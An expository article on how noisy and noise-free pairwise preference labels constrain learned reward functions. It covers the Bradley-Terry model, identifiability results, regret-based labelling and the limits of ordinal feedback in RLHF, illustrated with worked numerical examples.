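# Noisy and Deterministic Preference Labels in Reward Learning

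## Rewards, comparisons and the sigmoid link

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from human judgements. A reward function gives each behaviour or answer a number, its reward, for how good it is. A second stage of training then adjusts a policy, the model that produces the behaviour, to earn more reward. The approach suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a convincing backflip. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF began largely in control problems and became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

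The human judgements are usually comparisons. A labeller looks at two behaviours and picks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. The label shows which behaviour the labeller chose, but not how much better it was. Whether a learner can work out that difference from many labels depends on the mistakes labellers make and on what the learner assumes about those mistakes.

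### Why people compare instead of scoring

Scores give a margin as well as an order, unlike comparisons, but they are harder to keep consistent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Judges may also start from different baselines, so that one judge's 6 is another's 8. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives this as the reason for using preferences rather than absolute scores to check an AI judge against a human.

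*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for using comparisons instead of scores. An AI model produced work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored each document against a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points, and also chose between pairs of documents. The order from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time. A rubric total is not the same as an overall score out of ten, so the result counts against rubrics more directly than against scoring in general. Single comparisons were unreliable, with the better document winning only about 67% of the time, but pooling many of them produced a near-perfect order.

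The pattern also holds for more ordinary tasks. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converts each rater's scores for image captions into the comparisons they imply, so that agreement can be measured the same way for both methods. Raters still agreed with one another more when they had compared captions directly. One explanation, from *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), is that people agree more on how items rank than on how good each one is. AI judges also benefit from comparison. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, models judged more accurately when they saw two answers side by side, even though the task was to score each one.

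Comparisons can help the learner as well as the labeller. Christiano and colleagues replaced them with the exact total reward for each clip, which no human could supply, and the learned reward function was worse on the robotics tasks. They suspected that the rewards varied too much in scale for a network to fit easily. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Comparisons are now the norm in language-model training. Labellers often use a five- or eight-point scale to rate how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a winner and a loser before training. Any information about margins must then come from a source other than these ratings.

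### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices back to rewards requires an assumption about how the one depends on the other. Write r(A) for the reward of option A, and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the reward gap between A and B. A link function is the curve that turns this gap into a probability of choosing the better option. The simplest link is a step: the labeller always picks the option with the higher reward, however small the gap. Labels of this kind are deterministic, or noise-free. The usual choice in reward learning is a smoother curve, the sigmoid link, and the assumption that labellers follow it is the Bradley-Terry model:

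P(A chosen over B) = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The inverse temperature β measures how reliable the labeller is. At β = 0, the probability is σ(0) = 1/2 whatever the gap Δ, so every answer is a coin flip. As β grows, the curve steepens around Δ = 0, and the probability for any positive gap rises towards 1. In the limit, the sigmoid becomes the step function and the labels become deterministic, except for exact ties, which stay at 50% for every finite β.

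The running example is three answers to the same question, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A is slightly better than B, and both are much better than C.

| Comparison | Gap Δ | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 99.3% | 100% |
| B over C | 1.5 | 50% | 82% | practically 100% | 100% |
| A over C | 2 | 50% | 88% | practically 100% | 100% |

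At β = 1, the labeller mislabels the close pair, A and B, more than a third of the time and the easy pair, A and C, about one time in eight. At β = 10, the labeller mislabels A and B about once in 150 comparisons and almost never mislabels the other pairs.

Any two of the three percentages in the β = 1 column determine the third. The odds of A beating B are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, and the odds of B beating C are e^1.5, or about 4.48 to 1. Their product is e^2, or about 7.39 to 1, which is the odds of A beating C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this multiplication rule alone implies the model. If odds multiply along a chain in this way, each option must have a single strength, and the log-odds of any comparison must be the difference between the two options' strengths.

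### Where the sigmoid comes from

The link function can also be derived from the labeller's perception. Suppose the labeller perceives each reward with some error, as r(A) + ε_A and r(B) + ε_B, and picks the option with the higher total. Economists call this a random utility model. The labeller picks A whenever ε_B is less than ε_A + Δ, so the link function depends entirely on how the errors are distributed.

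Let the two errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error no larger than x is exp(−e^(−βx)). If A's error happens to equal x, then B loses with probability exp(−e^(−β(x+Δ))). Averaging over all the values x could take, and substituting t = e^(−βx), gives

P(A chosen over B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t(1 + e^(−βΔ))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) = σ(βΔ).

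The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/β, so a larger β means smaller errors. At β = 1, the standard deviation is more than twice the gap between A and B, which is why the labeller mixes them up so often. At β = 10, it is about a quarter of the gap.

The Gumbel distribution is chosen partly because it gives the sigmoid, but it also has a rationale, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution tends, for many common kinds of stimulus, towards a Gumbel. If it is their average, its distribution tends towards the normal, and the link becomes the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. In practice the two fitted models are usually very similar. A stronger assumption, which real labels may not satisfy, is that the errors have the same spread for every option and every person.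 Bierlaire's lecture slides on choice modelling, *Logit with multiple alternatives*, list this among the main assumptions.

The version based on the normal distribution came first, in the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that the same person, judging the same pair on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. He used these fluctuations to build a scale of measurement, which he applied to qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model as a way of rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recalls that his interest came from taste and smell tests, where no natural scale exists and tasters tire quickly. One of his and Terry's early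 examples concerned roast pork from pigs on different diets. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on the other options available.

### Fitting a reward function to the answers

In reward learning the rewards are unknown and the labels are all there is. Given a candidate reward function r̂, the Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to every label in the dataset. Maximum likelihood means choosing the r̂ that makes the whole set of labels most probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities together is awkward, so one takes logarithms and flips the sign, which leaves a sum to minimise:

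loss = −Σ log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)).

This is the logistic loss. Suppose r̂ is 1.5 higher for B than for C. A label that favours B adds 0.20 to the loss, and a label that favours C adds 1.70. The gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite result, so a label for B widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.18, and a label for C narrows it with one of magnitude 0.82. With many labels on this one pair, the gradients cancel when the model's predicted share of wins for B equals the share in the data.

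The standard loss omits β, which in effect sets it to 1, so the labeller's reliability changes the scale of the fitted rewards. If the labels on A, B and C came from someone with β = 10, the fitted gaps would approach 5 and 15 instead of 0.5 and 1.5.

In a small example that Bradley works through by hand, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. They preferred the second version to the first in 112 of 140 trials, and the fitted model predicted just under 116. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but tasters compared both with the first two, and the fitted strengths imply that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time. Pooling the comparisons this way is reliable only if the model's assumption holds. Bradley tested it and found that the gaps between predicted and actual counts were no larger than chance would produce.

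Modern reward models replace the table of strengths with a neural network, which can also rate options nobody has compared. For text, developers typically take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for each answer, and train it on the same loss. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward for each moment of a clip, and they compared clips by adding up these rewards. With 700 human comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

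Other runs of the experiments used a simulated labeller, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward and declared a tie when the two were equal. Its labels were deterministic, but the network was still trained on them with a loss designed for noisy labels.

### Order, size and what the labels can settle

Information about a reward function can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal information is about which option is better, such as A over B and B over C. Cardinal information is about the relative sizes of the gaps, such as B's lead over C being three times A's lead over B. Rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C would preserve that order but put nearly all of the distance between A and B. The difference can matter a good deal in training. Christiano and colleagues considered the relative magnitudes of rewards important to learning on the robotics tasks, so they ruled out the shortcut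 they had used on Atari, which kept little more than each reward's sign.

A feature of the reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it. Usually some changes to the rewards leave the data unchanged, so a claim of identifiability must list those changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model there are two. The first is adding the same constant to every reward. This leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so rewards of 12, 11.5 and 10 predict the same choices as 2, 1.5 and 0. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their fitted rewards to an average of zero. The second is multiplying every reward by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant. The formula depends only on the product βΔ, so rewards of 4, 3 and 0 from a labeller with β = 0.5 predict the same choices as 2, 1.5 and 0 at β = 1. Thurstone had already met both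 problems. He called the origin of his scale arbitrary and used the spread of the observer's own perceptions as its unit.

Both changes leave the ratio of the gaps at three to one. This ratio cannot be recovered from deterministic labels, because rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 always produce the same labels as rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0. But if a labeller follows the sigmoid with β = 1, A beats B 62% of the time under the first set of rewards and 87% under the second.

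## What noise-free labels reveal about reward

Deterministic labels never vary, so a million comparisons of A, B and C contain no more information than one comparison of each pair. The two sets of rewards above both fit these labels, and so do 1,000, 999 and −5. In general, if a reward function r fits deterministic labels on separate options, so does h(r) for any strictly increasing function h.

Comparing more answers does not reveal how far apart the rewards are. If a fourth answer, D, beats B and loses to A, then r(D) lies between r(B) and r(A), but the labels do not determine where, or how far apart r(B) and r(A) are. These missing distances are harmless if a policy only has to pick the best answer, but not if it has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

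### A risky choice that the labels cannot settle

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a small example of such a failure. They study labels on segments, which are short stretches of behaviour like the video clips in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Researchers usually assume that labellers compare segments by the sum of the rewards in each. Noise-free labels can fail to meet even the lenient standard that Knox and colleagues set for identifiability, which requires only that unlimited labels recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

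In the example, an agent makes a single decision. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action wins a reward of r_win half the time and loses 10 the other half, so its expected reward is

½ × r_win − ½ × 10 = r_win/2 − 5.

The risky action is therefore better than the safe one if r_win is above 10 and worse if it is below 10. But the labeller sees only whether the result was a win, a loss or a safe choice. For any positive r_win, the labeller prefers the win to the safe choice and the safe choice to the loss.

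| Reward for winning | Noise-free labels | Expected reward of risky action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | win over safe, safe over loss | 0.5 | risky |
| 9 | win over safe, safe over loss | −0.5 | safe |

If the true reward for winning is 11 and the learner estimates it as 9, the estimate fits every label but trains the policy to play safe, which is the wrong action. This mistake reduces reward by only 0.5 per decision on average. But the labels would be the same if winning were worth 1,000, and always playing safe would then reduce average reward by 495 per decision.

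Another counterexample from Knox and colleagues involves no chance. In a version with simple numbers, an agent can leave a room directly, in one move with a reward of −10, or take a detour of two ordinary moves. The detour is the better route if each ordinary move has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but the worse one if each has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. A labeller who only compares segments one move long never compares the two whole routes, and gives the same labels in both cases because the ordinary moves tie with one another and beat the direct exit. Longer segments do not solve the problem in general, because for any fixed segment length a room can have a longer detour.

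Noise would not fully solve this problem either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels on single moves could reveal that an ordinary move is 6 better than the direct exit, but the rewards could then be −4 and −10 or −7 and −13. The detour is better in the first case (−8 against −10) and worse in the second (−14 against −13). The same problem can arise in any task whose length can vary. An agent that loses 1 point per step will hurry to its goal, but if 2 points are added to the reward for every step, it will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers often give every episode the same number of steps.

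### Labelling decisions instead of outcomes

Their proposed solution is to change the assumption about what labellers compare. The regret of an action is the expected reward that the agent gives up by taking it instead of the best one. For a segment σ, the regrets add up:

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

The sum runs over each situation s in the segment and the action a taken there. V\*(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards if the agent always acts optimally, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. A labeller who follows this model prefers the segment with less regret.

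In the risky example, the two reward functions now produce different labels. If winning is worth 11, the risky action is the right decision and has no regret, even when it loses. The safe action has a regret of 0.5, so the labeler prefers a losing gamble to a safe choice. If winning is worth 9, the labeler prefers a safe choice even to a winning gamble.

The general proof requires only the ranking of segments by regret. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal, so the segments that no other segment beats are those with only optimal actions. With labels on all pairs of segments, a learner can find these segments, identify the optimal actions in each situation and recover the best policies. This works for noise-free labels, and for noisy ones if the segment with less regret wins more than half the time.

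Regret labels require the labeller to work out which action has the higher expected reward. Someone who prefers a gamble that lost to a safe choice must already know the odds and the stakes, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic where labellers lack expertise. The labels also identify the best policy only for the environment in which the labeller gave them. For example, rewards of 11 and 1,000 for winning produce the same regret labels at even odds. If the chance of winning fell to 30%, the risky action would have an expected reward of −3.7 in one case and 293 in the other, and the learner could not determine from the labels which was correct.

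In a delivery game played on a grid, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did. But the game involved no chance, so the result does not show whether people would prefer a good gamble that lost.

### Sums and gambles

Labels comparing single options reveal only their order, because they don't compare the size of one difference in reward with another. Comparing combinations of options makes this possible. Suppose the labeller chooses between a pair of answers that are each as good as B and a pair made up of A and C. If rewards add up, the first pair is worth 2r(B) and the second is worth r(A) + r(C). Preferring the first pair therefore shows that r(B) is above the midpoint between r(A) and r(C), or equivalently that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B.

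If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, "B and B" totals 3 and "A and C" totals 2, so the labeller picks "B and B". If the rewards are 2, 0.1 and 0, "B and B" totals only 0.2, and the labeller picks "A and C". One noise-free label therefore distinguishes two reward functions that no number of labels on single answers could distinguish. The same kind of comparison would also settle the risky example. A win and a loss together are worth r_win − 10, so a labeller who prefers them to two safe choices shows that the gamble is worth taking.

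Gambles work in much the same way. Offer the labeller either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A labeller who ranks gambles by their expected reward picks B if

r(B) > p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(C).

Let q be B's position on a scale from 0 at C to 1 at A, so that q = (r(B) − r(C)) / (r(A) − r(C)). The labeller picks B whenever q is greater than p. Each label shows whether q is above or below p, and the learner can choose the next p to halve the remaining range. With rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C, q is 0.05, and the search goes as follows.

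| Chance of A in the gamble | Expected reward of the gamble | Labeller picks | Range left for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 12.5% | 0.25 | gamble | 0 to 0.125 |
| 6.25% | 0.125 | gamble | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 3.125% | 0.0625 | B | 0.03125 to 0.0625 |

Ten labels narrow the range to less than a thousandth of the scale. With rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, the search would end sooner, because the labeller would pick B over the 50% gamble and then find the 75% gamble exactly as good as B.

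These inferences depend on how the labeller values combinations. A second B may be worth less than the first, and some people dislike risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2 million or nothing. This choice breaks the expected-reward rule if reward means money, and a learner would wrongly conclude that $900,000 is more than half of $2 million. If reward instead means the benefit the money brings, the choice follows the rule and shows that $900,000 brings more than half the benefit of $2 million. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's economic theory defines utility in this second way, as the scale on which a person's choices between gambles follow expected value.

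### What labels on whole runs can fix

In tasks with many steps, the return of a run is the total of the rewards along the way, so how much cardinal information the labels hold depends on which rewards can occur together. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the limits of what unlimited noise-free labels can reveal about reward.

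If the labels compare fragments of runs, then in the best environments they determine everything about the reward except its unit. In the worst, they determine only the order of the rewards for individual moves and which of those rewards are zero. The risky example is one of the worst, since no run contains both a win and a loss. If the labels compare only complete runs from the start, they also cannot detect some ways of moving reward from one step to another, and there may be other differences they cannot detect. If they compare lotteries over complete runs, the learner can recover the return of every run up to a choice of unit and a constant, which is enough to rank all policies.

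The formal statements need some notation. A transition (s, a, s′) is a move from state s to state s′ by action a, and R(s, a, s′) is its reward. The return of a run is G = Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A noise-free labeller always prefers the larger G. Four kinds of change to R matter:

- Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.
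- A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the order of the rewards for single transitions and leaves zero rewards at zero.
- k-initial potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a function of the state that equals k in every starting state and 0 in every terminal state.
- A mask changes the rewards of certain transitions arbitrarily.

| Theorem | What the labeller compares | Changes to R that leave the labels the same |
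|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | fragments of possible runs | always scaling and masks of impossible transitions; never anything beyond zero-preserving monotonic transformations and these masks |
| 3.11 | complete possible runs from a starting state | at least k-initial shaping, scaling and masks of unreachable transitions |
| 3.12 | lotteries over those complete runs, ranked by expected G | exactly k-initial shaping, scaling and masks of unreachable transitions |

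Each of the two limits in Theorem 3.10 is reached in some environments. Shaping doesn't change how complete runs compare, because its terms cancel. The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained from Φ on entering it, so only the term for the starting state remains, and every return changes by −k. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in environments that involve chance, noise-free comparisons of runs are not enough to find the best policy, although Bradley-Terry labels on the same runs are.

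Skalse and Abate reach a more favourable result by letting the labeller rank every conceivable run, including runs that the environment does not allow. If γ is at least 0.5, this ranking alone determines the returns up to a choice of unit and an added constant, because the timing of rewards can weight them as probabilities would in a gamble. At γ = 0.5, the steps of a run have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2. A run that earns r(B) at every step has a return of 2r(B), and a run that earns r(A) once and r(C) ever after has a return of r(A) + r(C). Comparing the two runs therefore amounts to comparing r(B) with the average of r(A) and r(C). Earning r(A) twice before switching to r(C) gives A three quarters of the weight, as a gamble with a 75% chance of A would.

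Choosing when to earn each reward can give A any share of the weight if γ is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the first step outweighs all later steps combined, so some shares are impossible. The proof then fails, though the result may still hold.

In the risky example, this method would require a run in which the agent wins and later loses, but the game ends after one decision. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their result can fail when the labeller ranks only possible runs, particularly in environments that branch like a tree. They consider a ranking that includes impossible runs more relevant because designers rarely know in advance which runs are possible and may want to use the reward function in other environments. Someone would still have to describe or simulate the impossible runs for the labeller.

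### Rewards built from features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists option x's score on each feature and w lists the weights. A label that favours x over y means that w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) > 0. The weights for which the left side is zero form a plane (a hyperplane if there are more than three features), and the label rules out all weights on one side of it.

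For example, suppose the reward for an answer depends on its accuracy, with weight w, and its brevity, with weight 1 − w. One answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. The more accurate answer has the higher reward only if 0.3w > 0.6(1 − w), which means w is above two thirds. A label in its favour therefore gives the learner a lower bound on w, and labels on other pairs can tighten that bound.

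How much noise-free labels reveal about the reward depends on which pairs are compared. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows this for weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A learner that chooses its own pairs can find the weights to any precision by roughly halving the range of possible weights in one direction at a time. If the learner can't choose the pairs, it may never find the weights. For example, when one option in every pair is better on all the features, all such weights predict the same labels, so the learner can predict every label correctly without knowing anything more about the weights.

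*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to neural-network reward functions for robots, where the cuts are no longer flat. If every label is correct, no cut removes the true reward function, but a single false label removes it permanently. The method therefore makes more cautious cuts that allow for a set number of errors in each batch of labels.

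The cardinal information in these examples comes partly from the assumption that the reward is linear, which labels on single options cannot confirm. If w·φ(x) puts all the options in the right order, so does e^(w·φ(x)), but with different gaps between their rewards. A learner that considered both forms possible could learn only the order.

### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward function need only the order of the rewards. A system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest reward will choose A from the running example whether B's reward is 1.5 or 0.1. Order is also enough for an agent that knows exactly what each of its actions will lead to, if the labels compare those complete outcomes.

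Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue on similar grounds that a reward model need only preserve order. Its purpose is to identify better answers, so it does not have to predict how often people will choose them. Their condition, order consistency, is that for any two different options x and y,

(r̂(x) − r̂(y)) × (r(x) − r(y)) > 0.

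This means r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing h, which is exactly what noise-free labels on separate options can provide. Sun and colleagues consider this relationship sufficient for methods that generate several answers and keep the best, and for contextual bandits, in which an agent makes one choice in each situation and receives a reward. They therefore treat the Bradley-Terry model as optional and propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative.

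The risky example meets their condition, but the agent can still choose the wrong action. Rewards of 11, 0 and −10 are in the same order as rewards of 9, 0 and −10, yet the best action is different. The argument fails when the agent has to average over outcomes, because an increasing function preserves the order of rewards but not always the order of their averages. The argument holds if the reward model scores actions instead of outcomes, because the agent then only needs a correct ranking of the risky and safe actions by expected reward. The problem does not arise in this form for a language model that answers a single question, since the answer it picks is itself the outcome.

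Averages matter again when one model has to answer many prompts and cannot give the best answer to all of them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two possible models on three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The second slightly improves the other two answers, by 0.2 each. The second model gives the better answer on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best available model when given only which answer is better for each prompt. In a real training run, they found that the overall loss fell but the loss on 27% of the tracked prompts rose. A higher loss does not necessarily mean a worse answer, but this result suggests that training does trade worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others.

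The cost can be large even with perfect labels. Suppose a model has to use the same method for three questions, and the methods earn these rewards:

| Method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful method is best overall, though it isn't the best on any single question. If it earned 0.1 on each question instead of 0.9, it would be the worst of the three, but the labels would be the same. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use an example of this form in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* to show how training on comparisons can go wrong. Counting how many rivals each method beats favours the fast method, and they treat this counting as equivalent to standard RLHF.

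Zhao and colleagues also prove a general result for models that face far more questions than they have methods. For any training procedure, there is some reward function for which the model falls short of the best achievable result even with unlimited noise-free labels, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of methods. This is a worst case, but they suspect that something similar happens when models learn to reason. When they used an AI model to label pairs of correct solutions, it usually chose the one that did not backtrack. But backtracking may be a good habit overall even if it is unnecessary on an easy problem.

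In their model, a small amount of cardinal feedback, gathered by asking directly about the size of rewards, can keep the shortfall within a constant factor. The number of questions need only grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of methods. Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. They gathered judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and labellers reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than picking the better answer.

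## How noisy labels reveal the size of reward differences

Ordinary preference labels can also supply cardinal information if the labeller errs more often on pairs with closer rewards. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this pattern, so a learner can use the labeller's error rate on a pair to infer the difference between the two rewards.

### From win rates back to gaps

Suppose a labeller compares A with B many times, judging afresh each time, and picks A in a share p of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), which leaves a share of 1 − p = e^(−βΔ)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) for B. Dividing A's share by B's gives odds of p/(1 − p) = e^(βΔ), and taking logarithms gives

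βΔ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A winning. It is 0 when the labeller splits evenly and grows without limit as p approaches 1. For the three answers with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, a labeller with β = 1 would produce roughly these results in 1,000 comparisons of each pair:

| Comparison | Wins in 1,000 | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 622 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
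| B over C | 818 | 4.49 | 1.50 |
| A over C | 881 | 7.40 | 2.00 |

The log-odds match the true gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, and they add up to the 2.0 for A over C, as the sigmoid model requires. If A had beaten C 950 times instead, the log-odds would be 2.94, and no three rewards could fit all the results under that model. Real counts vary by chance, so a small mismatch would be weak evidence against the model.

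With a deterministic labeller, all three log-odds would be infinite.

Noisy labels also let the learner make the choice that noise-free labels left open, between a safe reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of r_win and −10. The gamble is worth taking if the reward difference between a win and the safe result is larger than the difference between the safe result and a loss. A labeller with β = 0.1 prefers the safe result to a loss 73% of the time. The same labeller prefers a win to the safe result 75% of the time if r_win is 11, and 71% of the time if it is 9. The learner can therefore decide without knowing β, by checking whether the labeller prefers a win to the safe result more often than the safe result to a loss.

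### Equally often noticed differences

Nineteenth-century psychologists used people's mistakes to measure how well they could discriminate small differences. In 1892, Cattell and Fullerton summarised more than 20,000 judgements of weights, lights and arm movements in *The Psychophysics of Movement*. They rated observers by the difference each could judge correctly 75% of the time. For weights of about 100 grams, this difference averaged 6.2 grams, while judging correctly 99% of the time required a difference of about 21 grams. Large differences with few mistakes gave nearly the same rating as small differences with many, which suggests that the curve they used to relate mistakes to differences fitted the observers well. They also noted that they could not measure an observer's discrimination if the observer made no mistakes.

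Cattell and Fullerton knew the weights and inferred how noisy the observer was. Reward learning must instead infer an unknown difference from the mistakes, as educational psychologists had to when they built scales for qualities such as good handwriting. They relied on the rule that differences people notice equally often are equal, which later writers named after Fullerton and Cattell. The 1892 summary was more cautious. It treated the observer's error as a physical quantity and denied that it measured sensation directly, though Fullerton did not fully agree with that part.

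The rule can fail, as Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). Suppose judges' perceptions of three handwriting specimens have spreads of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If the second specimen is 1 point better than the first, and the third is 1.5 points better than the second, judges notice each difference 71% of the time, which the rule implies would make the differences equal. Thurstone concluded that the rule holds only if all the specimens are equally ambiguous, and he doubted that this was true of English compositions.

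Economists had a different objection. From the early twentieth century, most of them took choices to reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe how the philosopher Patrick Suppes and others challenged this view, partly by studying choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Their aim was a utility scale u, the economist's counterpart of reward, on which

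P(w over x) ≥ P(y over z) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives conditions under which such a scale exists. The main one is that if people choose w over x at least as often as y over z, they must also choose w over y at least as often as x over z. The options must also vary finely enough to produce every intermediate win rate. The scale is then unique apart from its zero and its unit, and the proof does not require the link to be a sigmoid. With only three answers, however, the order of the win rates shows only that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B, and the conclusion that it is three times as large depends on the sigmoid.

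Even a unique scale is unique only for a given way of writing the model. Baccelli and Mongin call such a scale relatively cardinal. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, can also be written with strengths of e^r, so that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. At β = 1, A, B and C have strengths of 7.39, 4.48 and 1. These fit the labels as well as rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, but they can lead to different choices about gambles. B is 75% of the way from C to A in reward but only 54% of the way in strength. An agent that averages rewards would choose B over a 60% chance of A (and otherwise C), while one that averages strengths would take the gamble. The labels alone don't determine which scale an agent should average. The usual choice of r assumes that mistakes depend on differences in reward, with reward already defined as the quantity to average.

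### What noisy comparisons of runs determine

Skalse and colleagues make that assumption and ask how much a learner could recover about the rewards in a task with many steps. Their labeller follows the sigmoid with a known β, and compares runs by their return G. They prove two results for unlimited data:

| Theorem | What the noisy labeller compares | Changes to R that leave the win rates the same |
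|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | fragments of possible runs | only masks of impossible transitions |
| 3.9 | complete possible runs from a starting state | only k-initial shaping and masks of unreachable transitions |

Theorem 3.8 means that the learner recovers the exact reward of every possible move, not only the differences between rewards, because the fragments being compared can differ in length. One fragment can be empty, with a return of 0, so the log-odds of a single move being preferred to the empty fragment equal β times that move's reward.

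Comparing fragments of different lengths also solves the earlier problem of the agent leaving a room, where noisy labels on single moves could not show whether the detour was better than the direct exit. A labeller with β = 1 who compares the two whole routes prefers the detour 88% of the time if its total reward is −8 and the direct exit's is −10, and 27% of the time if the totals are −14 and −13. People would find it harder to compare a move with nothing at all, since it is not obvious what they should imagine.

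When labels compare complete runs, some uncertainty remains about the rewards for individual moves, but it is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Shaping doesn't change the differences between returns, so the learner can still rank policies, as it could with noise-free labels on lotteries.

Noisy labels on fragments therefore determine more about the reward than perfect labels do. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on unlimited data. With unlimited data, the learner sees every pair repeatedly and knows each win probability exactly. Many other kinds of noise, such as label flips that occur equally often on every pair, would not reveal the size of the reward differences.

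### The unit and the labeller's reliability

Both theorems assume that β is known. In practice the learner usually doesn't know it, and win rates alone don't determine the unit of the rewards because they depend only on the product βΔ. This is harmless for many purposes, since doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best or which gambles are worth taking.

The unit starts to matter when training combines the reward with a quantity that has its own scale. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty of strength τ for moving the policy away from its starting point. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward. If the policy starts out equally likely to give B or C and τ = 1, a reward gap of 1.5 in B's favour leads it to give B 82% of the time, and a gap of 3 raises that to 95%.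 Doubling τ would bring the 95% back down to 82%, so a developer who tunes τ by trial and error doesn't need to know the unit.

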